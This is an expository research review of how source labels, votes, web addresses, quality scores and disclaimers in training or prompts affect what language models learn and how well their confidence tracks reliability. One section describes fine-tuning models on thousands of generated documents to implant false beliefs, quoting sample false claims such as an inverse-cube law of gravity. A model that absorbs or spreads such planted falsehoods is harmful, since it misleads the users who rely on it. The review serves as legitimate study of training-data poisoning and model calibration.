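A report with 40 supporting citations would score 0.95 if two cited retracted papers without a warning. Citations that discuss the retraction are not penalized. But retractions are so rare overall that a system citing broadly could score about 0.998 without checking for retractions. The score becomes informative on disputed topics and in fields with a lot of fraud, where retracted papers are more common.

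## Experiments that label sources during training

In Gracia's test, the larger models chose the corrected version of a legal passage almost every time when a label in the prompt identified it. It is harder for a label in training text to help, because users later ask questions without it. The label helps only if it changed what the model learned from the text beside it.

### Random tags for reliable and unreliable sources

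In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first released in 2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether this happens. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people. Their source labels were random six-character strings, so the model could not already associate them with good or bad sources.

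The researchers replaced each person's name with an invented alias and wrote two types of short document. A definition gives a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag. A question-and-answer document uses only the alias, as in "Q: What did xyz do? A: Queen". The definition and the questions never appear together, so the model has to connect them through its weights.

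| Stage | Tag | People | Definitions | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reliable | 1,000 | Match the answers | Yes |
| First | Unreliable | 1,000 | Contradict the answers | Yes |
| Second | Reliable | 320 | Match the test answers | No |
| Second | Unreliable | 320 | Match the test answers | No |
| Second | Never seen before | 320 | Match the test answers | No |

In the first stage, the model could learn from the questions which tag marked reliable definitions. If an unreliable definition identified "abc" as Socrates, for example, the answers about "abc" might describe someone who lived in the UK. The second stage introduced new people and contained only definitions. All of these were correct, so a model that ignored the tags would later answer questions about all three groups equally well.

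The model answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had the reliable tag than about people whose definitions had the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant" and plot them as averages over 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. The gap was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model did worse on that test overall.

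The second stage did not reward this difference, because it had no questions to answer and the model predicted the definitions about equally well whichever tag they had. The first stage had therefore changed how the model learned from later text. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned something about how to learn even though they used only ordinary next-token training.

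Even with the tags, the model learned some of the unreliable definitions in the first stage, although the answers contradicted them, and its accuracy fell slightly.

### How reliable and how large

The tags in the main experiment always showed whether a definition was correct, which votes do not. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore varied the tags' accuracy. A fraction α of the definitions with the reliable tag were correct, and the same fraction of those with the unreliable tag were wrong. At α = 0.5 the tags carried no information, and the model treated them alike. The difference in how it treated them grew as α rose.

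This fraction can be compared with the odds calculations for votes. With equal numbers of both tags, seeing the reliable tag multiplies the odds that a definition is correct by

α / (1 − α)

An upvote that multiplies the odds by 1.5, as in the earlier illustration, is then about as informative as a tag with α = 0.6. The accepted mark in Chen's security sample multiplied the odds by 1.02, which corresponds to α ≈ 0.505, so a model would learn almost nothing about security from that mark.

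A very reliable label has a different risk. At α = 0.95, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the answers. It absorbed wrong definitions that had the reliable tag more than correct definitions that had the unreliable one. A model that had learned to rely on high scores might likewise absorb the bug in Lundblad's popular answer more readily.

The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. This may be partly because the test requires knowing facts about historical figures, which small models often lack. A 70-million-parameter model trained from scratch on a simple number task showed a weak effect, so neither large size nor pretraining is strictly necessary. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 and in an image-recognition network.

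The effect also depended on the tag's position. It was clear when the tag came before the person's name, either first or just after the alias. When the tag came last, the effect was weaker on ordinary questions and absent when the researchers asked for the name directly, because the model had already processed the claim by the time it reached the tag.

### Two possible mechanisms

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One concerns gradients. The gradient of a text is the set of weight changes that would make the model predict that text better. If a definition and a question about the same person have similar gradients, training on the definition also improves the answer to the question. The researchers measured this as

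alignment = average cosine similarity between the gradient of a definition and the gradients of its questions

They measured gradient alignment after the first stage, using people the model had not yet trained on. Alignment was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. The squared distance between gradients showed no difference or a slight one in the opposite direction, probably because the gradients for the reliable tag were also larger.

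Theory suggests that training on small batches of text encourages aligned gradients. Larger batches weakened the effect, and it nearly disappeared when a batch contained almost the whole dataset. But the model also did worse on everything else with large batches, so this is not strong evidence for the explanation.

The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model may store definitions with different tags in slightly different ways, then learn to retrieve the reliable ones when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations while it answered questions about an alias. The classifier could not identify which tag the alias's definition had carried, except when the definitions put the alias before the tag.

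In the standard format, then, the model probably did not look up the source of a claim when it answered. A label can make a model learn a claim less well without leaving a record of the poor source that the model could use to judge how confident to be. The model might still be less confident about a claim it learned weakly, but the experiment measured only correct answers.

Neither explanation predicts the result for the never-seen tag. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this tag than on those with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this. On that test, the model seems to have discounted the unreliable source without giving extra weight to the reliable one. The model did do better with the reliable tag than with the never-seen one when the researchers mixed all the data into a single training stage, which is closer to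 how pretraining works.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial datasets, and said that repeating the result on real training data was an important next step. Allen-Zhu and Li found a related effect in another artificial setting. Putting a special token before invented biographies, but not before unrelated text, helped a model memorise the biographies, as Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) describe in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*.

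A test with more realistic documents found a much smaller effect. In *Believe it or not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents that supported false claims. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, plausible invented ones, or none. Changing the cited sources made no real difference to how strongly the models adopted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

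The two results are compatible. Krasheninnikov's training data confirmed claims with one tag and contradicted claims with the other, a thousand times each. Slocum's documents contained no comparable record of well-known institutions being right about similar claims and invented institutions being wrong.

### Training on documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues also tried an explicit label, a statement that the document is false. For each claim, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They counted a model as believing a claim if it answered as though the claim were true.

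The claims varied in plausibility. One "egregious" claim was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A subtler one was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Others concerned recent events, such as a golfer's decision about joining a new league.

The researchers put different warnings at the top of every document:

| Warning | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| The document is synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Lower for egregious claims, little or no change for the others |
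| The same warning, plus a summary of which parts are false | Lower for egregious claims, little or no change for the others |
| The document is a fake from "Makebelievistan" | No reduction except for egregious claims |

When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models identified the disclaimer and classified the content as false. But training on the documents still made them adopt the plausible claims. So a model that can interpret a warning correctly in a prompt, as Gracia's larger models did, won't necessarily learn less from the text below a warning during training.

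The researchers did prevent belief in one condition, where they trained the model on conversations instead of documents. At the top of each conversation, they gave the false account, said it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed this instruction after training, the model no longer gave the false answers. The same approach with documents weakened belief but did not prevent it for every type of claim.

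Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned to play a role, which left its ordinary answers unchanged. A simpler possibility is that the model could copy the false answers from the instruction, so training changed its weights very little. This can't be the whole explanation, because the more detailed warnings also summarised the false account but did not have the same effect.

For forums, the result suggests that writing "obsolete" above an old answer may not stop a model from learning it. Most forum errors are much rarer than Slocum's claims, though. Models typically came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it, and only something like Lundblad's snippet, with thousands of copies on GitHub, comes close to that. A warning might work better against an error that appears five times.

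### Web addresses in front of the text

Metadata conditioning puts information about a document, such as its web address, in front of its text during pretraining. In MeCo, a version by Gao and colleagues, each document starts with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses the text alone, so that the model also works without addresses.

The model doesn't have to predict the address, but it can use it to predict everything that follows. With m for the label, the loss becomes:

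loss = −[log p(x₁ | m) + log p(x₂ | m, x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | m, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

If m were a vote score, swapping the scores of two answers would change every term in the loss for both, whereas the swap would have no effect on the loss if the training corpus omitted scores.

Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens in this way. It averaged 56.7 on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7 for a standard model trained on the same number of tokens. A standard model trained on 240 billion tokens also averaged 56.7, so the method matched it with a third less data. The method also helped models with between 600 million and 8 billion parameters.

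They then changed the label to find out what the model used it for.

| Label | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Site name, such as "en.wikipedia.org" | 56.7 |
| Full address | 56.8 |
| A random string for each site | 56.7 |
| A topic of two or three words, written by another model | 56.6 |

The random strings worked as well as the real addresses. A string like "7dsjuj3a-olp0" links a page to others carrying the same string but doesn't indicate that the page came from an encyclopedia. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little.

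This is partly encouraging for vote labels, because a model can benefit from a label it did not understand before training. But it also shows that the benefit need not come from learning which sources are reliable. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may just organise its knowledge better without learning anything about the quality of sources. Labelling pages by topic worked about as well as labelling them by source, which fits the second explanation.

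The addresses did affect answers when users supplied them. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site in the prompt, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan. So the model had learned how text tends to differ between sites, and this affected its accuracy, but someone still has to put a good address in the prompt to get the better answers.

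### What labels can cost

A model that always sees labels during training can come to depend on them. Without the final 10% of ordinary text, Gao and colleagues' model averaged 50.3 when tested without addresses, well below the standard model.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied a subtler drawback. They generated sentences in an artificial language with five levels of grammar and two possible sets of rules at each level (2⁵ = 32 possible grammars). Their labels gave the rules used at one, three or all five levels. Half of the training sentences had labels and half had blanks instead. They then gave the model the start of a sentence, without labels, and counted how often it completed it grammatically.

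| Levels labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With a prompt of only five tokens, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed. Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction in two. To continue a prompt x with text y, the model has to consider each possible label j:

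p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, j) × p(j | x), summed over all labels j

Labels make it easier for the model to learn what text with a given label looks like, p(y | x, j). But the model gets less practice at working out a missing label from the text, p(j | x). Only a long prompt contains enough clues to make up for this.

Similarly, a model trained with vote scores might become worse at judging an answer from its wording alone, and a user's short question would give it little other information. Higuchi's models failed even though half of their training data had no labels, so mixing in unlabelled text does not always prevent the problem.

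The same study is one of the few to measure calibration. When tested without labels, models trained with and without them had about the same calibration and average prediction loss. Since the loss reflects both calibration and resolution, resolution probably didn't improve either. In this artificial setting, labels improved the model's predictions overall only when they were also provided at test time, and the loss was then much lower.

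### Quality scores as labels

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared web addresses with labels for quality and topic. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. When the test prompt included five worked examples, a model trained with full addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on all 100 billion. Without examples, the average score was 46.9 with addresses and 46.7 for the standard model. The longer prompts may have helped for the reason Higuchi and colleagues give.

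Quality scores alone made no noticeable difference, and adding them to the addresses cancelled the addresses' benefit. The researchers also could not reproduce MeCo's gain using MeCo's training schedule, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

These scores were very different from votes, so the result doesn't show that models don't benefit from information about quality. The scores came from a classifier trained on a language model's ratings of how educational web pages were. Nobody had checked the pages, and the classifier saw only the text, so its scores contained no outside evidence. A vote can reflect something that the text doesn't show, such as what happened when a reader ran the code. The dataset had also already dropped pages that scored below 3 out of 5, which left only the labels 3, 4 and 5.

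A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), used the same classifier's scores in finer steps, as two-digit numbers from about 25 to 50. It also tested putting labels after the text, so the model had to predict them.

| Label | Average with label before the text | Average with label after the text |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, one digit | 46.6 | 47.1 |
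| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Five tokens with no information | 47.1 | – |

The standard model scored 46.7. Putting the two-digit score before the text saved as much training as the address had, with 60 billion tokens again matching 100 billion. The one-digit score helped only when placed after the text. The researchers suggest that learning to predict the two-digit score came at the expense of other learning, since the model became very accurate at predicting the score but worse at representing topics.

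BigCode's developers happened to choose the two less successful combinations. StarCoder's training data gave rough ranges of GitHub stars before the code, and StarCoder 2's gave exact vote scores after the answers. But the table's results are for classifier scores, not stars or votes, and the differences are small.

In the last row, putting the same five tokens in front of every document produced two-thirds of the gain from the two-digit score, even though those tokens added no information. The model learned to use them differently for documents of different quality, so it was detecting quality from the text itself. Some of the benefit of a label may therefore come from having extra tokens at the start, and any test of vote labels has to allow for this.

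### What an address leaves out

The answers to Mukhin's question about file sizes are all on the same page. Putting the page's address in front of the text therefore gives the same label to the corrected answer, which scored 1486, and the faulty adaptation, which scored 11. An address can help a model distinguish Stack Overflow from a joke site, but not a tested answer from a guess on the same page.

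A small invented example gives an idea of how much is lost. Two sites each have equal numbers of checked and unchecked answers:

| | Checked answers correct | Unchecked answers correct | Site average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Site B | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Overall, 65% of the answers are correct. A perfectly calibrated model that knows only the site would give 80% or 50% confidence, so its resolution is

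(0.15² + 0.15²) / 2 = 0.0225

A model that also knows which answers people had checked would have a resolution of

(0.25² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.35²) / 4 = 0.0475

The address provides less than half of the available resolution here. If both sites had the same average, it would provide none.

Developers now use metadata conditioning in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with 11 billion parameters active at a time. Its developers put the content type, language, domain and source before each training text. Two answers on one forum page would normally share all four, so these labels, like the page's address, would not distinguish between them.

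### What a vote label would need

The experiments suggest that the score should come before the answer, since Krasheninnikov's tags had little effect at the end of a definition. They also suggest that each answer should have its own score, probably on a fine-grained scale.

The score also has to help the model predict other text. Krasheninnikov's model learned to use the tags because definitions with the reliable tag helped it answer questions elsewhere in the training data. For a forum answer, the equivalent would be later documentation, working code or error reports that agree with it. A model trained only on answers and their scores would mostly learn what popular answers look like, and would have little evidence that highly scored answers are more often right.

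That evidence has to cover many different claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model on documents that each followed a tag stating the document's main claim. They wanted the model to treat any claim in the tag as its own knowledge. On simple questions about claims it had not trained on, it did so 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The tag stated the claim itself, not how well it had been checked, but the result shows that a model can apply what it learned about a tag to new content if it has seen enough examples.

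Stack Overflow's millions of scored answers provide enough examples, but scores also vary with an answer's age, length and topic. A model could learn that a high score means a long answer to a common beginner question, and never connect scores with correctness.

### An experiment with real votes

None of these experiments used vote counts, and StarCoder 2's results can't isolate the effect of its scores. A direct test of vote counts could adapt Krasheninnikov's two-stage experiment.

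In the first stage, researchers would train three copies of an open model on the same Stack Overflow pages, together with documentation and working code. The model should have at least a billion parameters, since the tag effect was hard to see in smaller ones. Only the scores would differ:

| Copy | Scores before the answers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Measures what the model already associates with high scores |
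| B | Real scores | Tests the votes |
| C | The same scores, shuffled among the answers on each page | Shows the effect of the format and the extra tokens alone |

Shuffling the scores within each page keeps the page's popularity and range of scores the same. If B did better than C, it would have to be because B's scores were attached to the answers that received them.

In the second stage, all three copies would train on pages about an invented programming library. Each page would have two answers that disagree, for example on whether a function's time limit is in seconds or milliseconds. The researchers would choose at random which answer got a score of 412 and which got −2, and vary which came first, so that length, style, age and web address could not explain a preference for the higher-scored answer. They would then ask each copy about the library without showing any scores.

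If scores had no effect, each copy would give the high-scoring answer half the time. With about 780 such pages, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55% at the usual 5% significance level. They should ask both short questions and longer ones with some context, because of Higuchi's results. Another set of pages could replace the low score with the words "this answer is wrong", to compare votes with Slocum's disclaimers.

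The invented library would show whether scores change what a model absorbs, but not whether they make its confidence more useful. To test that, the researchers would need real answers from the first stage with code they could run. They would ask each copy how likely the code is to work, run the code, and compare the copies' Brier scores. If the votes helped the model separate working code from broken code, copy B should show higher resolution than copy C.

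Security questions would be a good check on the result. Votes did not favour secure answers in Chen's sample, so a model that used scores sensibly would ignore them on these questions. Krasheninnikov's result at α = 0.95 suggests that a model might rely on them anyway. If it had learned from ordinary code that high scores tend to indicate good answers, it could absorb popular insecure answers more firmly than a model that had never seen a score.

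The test would not take a great deal of computing. One run of Krasheninnikov's experiment with the 2.8-billion-parameter model took about six hours on a single graphics processor. Real pages are much longer than the definitions used in that experiment, and the test needs several runs of each copy, but it does not require training a model from scratch.

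## Whether a model's confidence follows the reliability of its source

When a chatbot searches the web, the name of the site usually appears in the prompt next to the claim, so the model can take it into account. When it answers from memory, it relies on training text that usually no longer shows who checked what. Researchers can test how models weigh sources in the prompt by changing the named source while keeping the claim the same. It is harder to test whether a model's confidence in a remembered claim reflects the claim's source, because most developers don't publish their training data.

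### Named sources in the prompt

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They showed each model two tables about an invented person, building or product. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each came from an invented source. The model had to choose between the two versions. Since everything was fictional, it could rely only on what it had learned about kinds of sources. The researchers used 7,440 pairs of tables, each in both orders, and measured how much the sources changed the answer:

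source preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

If a model gives answer A a 50% probability when neither answer has a source, and 65% when A comes from a government agency and answer B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points.

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

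Repetition upset this order. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice under the same username, all the models favoured it over a single table from a government agency, with an average shift of 30 points. Two tables from two different users shifted the answers by 34 points, but naming both users above a single table shifted them by only 6. Repeating the table therefore had much more effect than naming a second user. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original order.

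Schuster and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. They trained the copy to answer as the original model did when it saw each table only once:

loss = 0.2 × D(without repetition) + 0.8 × D(with repetition)

D measures how far the copy's answer probabilities are from the original's. The first term preserves the model's source preferences, and the second penalises the copy for changing its answer when a table appears twice. The training data used newspapers and individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users.

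The training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points, when one table came from a government agency and the other had no source. The preference for the agency also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points. The method makes a model's ranking of sources more stable but doesn't correct a bad ranking.

### Real websites with reliability scores

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials. The researchers asked each model questions with numerical answers, such as a country's ratio of pupils to teachers in 1984. They then told the model that one of 132 real news sites had given a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or a third, half, twice or three times the true value. The sites' reliability scores combined several existing ratings.

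A model that weighs sources well should change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. But the correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability was only 0.02 to 0.06, where 0 means no relationship. This measure mixes questions with very different ranges of answers, which could hide an effect. Yet when the researchers compared two sites on the same question with the same degree of error, the models made the larger change for the more reliable site only 51% to 52% of the time.

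The models responded slightly more to a site's popularity than to its reliability (correlations of 0.07 and 0.03). Newer and larger models were better at recognising helpful figures, but no better at weighing sources.

| Model | Larger changes for more reliable sites (correlation) | Larger changes for figures closer to the truth (correlation) | Kept a correct first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
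| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

When a prompt asked the models to rate each site before answering again, their ratings were somewhat accurate, but the changes in their answers only partly followed those ratings. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the sites' real scores. The changes in the answers had a correlation of 0.46 with the ratings, but only 0.09 with the real scores.

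The researchers assigned the figures in this test, so reliable sites gave false ones as often as unreliable sites did. Following the reliable sites would therefore not have produced better answers, though it should on the real web. GPT-5, the newest model tested, is also more than a year old.

The two studies are consistent if models mainly recognise types of sources. A name is enough to distinguish a government agency from a social media user, but distinguishing two news sites requires knowing their track records. Training can teach a model a source's track record, as it did with Krasheninnikov's tags.

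Even when sources in the prompt openly disagree, a model may not mention it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gave models 100 contested questions with conflicting documents. In GPT-5.4 Mini's answers, about half of the claims were supported by one document and contradicted by another. Asking for a balanced answer barely changed this. The measure counts a claim that acknowledges both sides as supported by both documents, so many of the claims that one document contradicted were probably one-sided.

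### What a model's confidence is made of

For answers from memory, researchers usually measure confidence from token probabilities, from agreement across samples or from a percentage that the model states.

Token probabilities are the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. To measure agreement, researchers ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answer is the same. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), for example, compares an answer with three more samples, so its agreement score can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1.

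For a one-word answer, the probability a model assigns nearly matches the share of its samples that give that answer. If a model gives "53" a probability of 70%, about 70% of its samples will be "53". Asking again therefore can't expose an error that training made highly probable. Agreement between samples may exaggerate the model's confidence, because researchers often sample at a setting that favours likely answers. At a temperature of 0.7, a choice between two answers at 80% and 20% becomes 88% and 12%.

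A stated percentage is generated text and need not match the other two. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of four options. Only one option could be right, so the four percentages should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, their total averaged 135% to 243% when the answer came from the user and 198% to 315% when it appeared as the model's own.

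In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), Xia, Schoenegger and Roth searched the public training data of the OLMo models for the origin of these percentages. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts about its subject and ten that only contained similar language about confidence. They then estimated each text's influence on the stated percentage by comparing gradients.

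The texts about the subject had more influence in only about 44% of comparisons in OLMo 2 13B, compared with about 59% in the smaller OLMo 2 7B. The larger model may therefore have learned its percentages more from how people express confidence than from what they wrote about the question. Xia and colleagues warn that individual influence estimates are noisy, so the averages are more informative than any single example.

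### Why frequency can stand in for checking

None of the three measures directly includes a record of who checked a claim. Token probabilities do reflect how often claims appear in the corpus. Suppose a question appears n times in otherwise interchangeable contexts, and the text gives answer A k times and answer B the rest of the time. If p is the probability the model gives to A, these answers contribute

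loss = −k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p = k/n. If 70 of 100 pages give A, that means predicting A with 70% probability, whether or not A is true. A real model also generalises from other text, so the match is approximate. But *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model recalls it.

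Frequency is often a reasonable substitute for vetting, because people tend to copy code that worked for them and a widely read claim has more chances of being corrected. In two of the four cases below, however, frequency doesn't indicate how well something was vetted.

| | Common in the corpus | Rare in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and well checked | Einstein's birthday | The erratum to an obscure internet standard |
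| Wrong or unchecked | Lundblad's original code for file sizes | A guess in a forum thread that nobody answered |

A model that relies on frequency will be too confident in Lundblad's code and not confident enough in the erratum.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, studied this with questions about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. They estimated popularity from Wikipedia because they couldn't see the models' training data. When ChatGPT was wrong, its answer was better known than the correct one in roughly 40% to 70% of cases. For example, a model asked who directed a film may name a more famous director, or the film's producer, whose name often appears with the film's.

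ChatGPT was also more confident in its wrong answers about songs when Wikipedia articles mentioned the song and the wrong performer together more often. The correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.18 among correct answers. Basketball players showed almost no such relationship, and they rarely appear in the same article as their birthplace.

Ni and colleagues then used popularity to adjust the models' confidence. Across six models, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 77% to 25%, and overall calibration improved. The adjustment worked because correct answers were usually associated with the question even more strongly than wrong ones were. Frequency is therefore a useful signal of truth, but the models' own probabilities reflected it poorly. The same adjustment would probably raise confidence in an error that had been copied thousands of times.

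### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined rarely mentioned facts that can't be inferred from any pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the corpus has no errors.

The argument uses an idea from Alan Turing. The share of observations seen exactly once in a sample is an estimate of how much the sample has missed. If many birthdays appear once, many others probably don't appear at all, and for those the model can only produce a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

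error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that are one-off facts, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of examples. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. With s = 0.2 and no miscalibration, the minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples but only about 8% for one million, so it comes close to 20% only when the sample is very large.

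The theorem is about how often a fact appears in the training text, not how well anyone checked it. A constant that three engineers verified and published once is a one-off fact, but a guess that ten websites copied is not. The theorem also assumes that the training text is correct, though Kalai and colleagues note that real corpora contain many errors and that models repeat some of them.

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities because miscalibration raises the loss. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks make overconfidence worse by giving "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can only raise the score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold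 t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

Such a rule still depends on resolution. In the earlier example, checked answers are 90% correct and unchecked ones 50%. With a threshold of 80% and a penalty of four points for a wrong answer, a model that gives every answer 70% confidence would decline all the questions and score zero. A model that can distinguish the two groups would answer the checked half and average 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points on those questions. Better grading can encourage a model to express uncertainty, but it can't provide information about which claims people checked.

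### Answers that change under pressure

A model can also give the same answer in every sample and still abandon it easily. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When misleading context was added to the prompt, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

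They suspected that answers are more stable when the model also knows related facts. Their neighbour-consistency score is

score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p₀ is the share of correct samples for the main question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for related questions. If the main question asks who held a post at a mathematics organisation, the related ones might concern that person's career.

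Xu and colleagues compared questions with high and low scores, using only those the model had answered with perfect consistency. The table shows how much accuracy fell when other agents applied pressure.

| Model | Lowest 35% of scores | Highest 35% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

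Related knowledge therefore adds information that agreement on a single question doesn't provide. But calculating the score requires the correct answers, so a user can't use it to check whether an unfamiliar claim is true. A popular error can also be consistent with related material, such as tutorials that explain the faulty code and projects that use it.

Xu and colleagues also trained a model to give the same answer whatever the surrounding context. On 100 newly learned facts, its accuracy under pressure averaged 61%, compared with 33% for the better of two standard methods. This training would help protect a checked fact from misleading text, but the researchers acknowledge that it might also make a model repeat an error it had learned, even when the context corrects it.

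### Comparisons with forum scores and expert ratings

No published experiment seems to have compared a language model's confidence in Stack Overflow answers with their scores or accepted marks. The closest is a small study of Reddit by Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2024), *Do LLMs Find Human Answers To Fact-Driven Questions Perplexing?* They measured the perplexity of 7,534 answers to 409 questions:

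perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

Seegmiller and colleagues found that answers with higher scores generally had lower perplexity under a model with 1.3 billion parameters. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

This is weak evidence that the model recognised reliable answers. Low perplexity can come from familiar wording as well as a familiar claim. A reply that answered a question about cheap shoes by recommending a few good pairs instead had a perplexity of only 7.8 but a poor score, while a popular reply about silverfish had a perplexity of 113.8. Many of the questions were also barely factual. Another model had selected the questions as factual, but both human reviewers agreed with its classification for only 41% of a sample.

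Scientific papers show a trend in the opposite direction. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) examined 8,005 conference papers and found that reviewers gave slightly higher ratings to papers with higher perplexity, though the correlation was as low as 0.03 for some models. Reviewers reward originality, which makes text harder to predict, so perplexity isn't a general measure of how well a text has been vetted.

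Reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) allow a more direct test because they label statements with confidence levels, such as "medium confidence", based on the evidence and on agreement among experts. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to choose among four confidence levels for each.

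| | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
| Three educated non-experts | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| Small model trained on 7,794 other labelled statements | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

Most of the models overestimated the experts' confidence, especially for statements the experts had labelled low or medium. Gemini 2.5 Pro had probably seen many of the labels in training, because the reports had been public for years and each label appeared in the same sentence as its claim. It still recovered fewer than half of the labels, so keeping a vetting signal in the text doesn't guarantee that a model will retain it. With web search, the model may have found the reports and read the labels.

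A model may also retain more information than it expresses. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) tested 22 open models on 45,134 medical claims graded by strength of evidence. The grades were recoverable from the models' internal activations, but not from the grades the models stated. Models may therefore lose some of the distinction between stronger and weaker evidence when they put their confidence into words, and better training could reduce that loss.

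### Judging a claim by its content

An optimist might argue that a capable model doesn't need votes, because a vote is only indirect evidence that an answer is correct and adds almost nothing if the model can check the answer itself. The results of Ashkinaze and colleagues offer some support, since newer models became better at recognising true figures but not at weighing sources.

The argument works when the check separates right from wrong answers. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, and a check passes every correct answer but only 1% of wrong ones. Passing the check multiplies the odds by 100 and raises the chance to 99.0%. An upvote that then multiplies the odds by 1.5 raises the chance only to 99.3%. Without the check, the same upvote would raise the chance from 50% to 60%.

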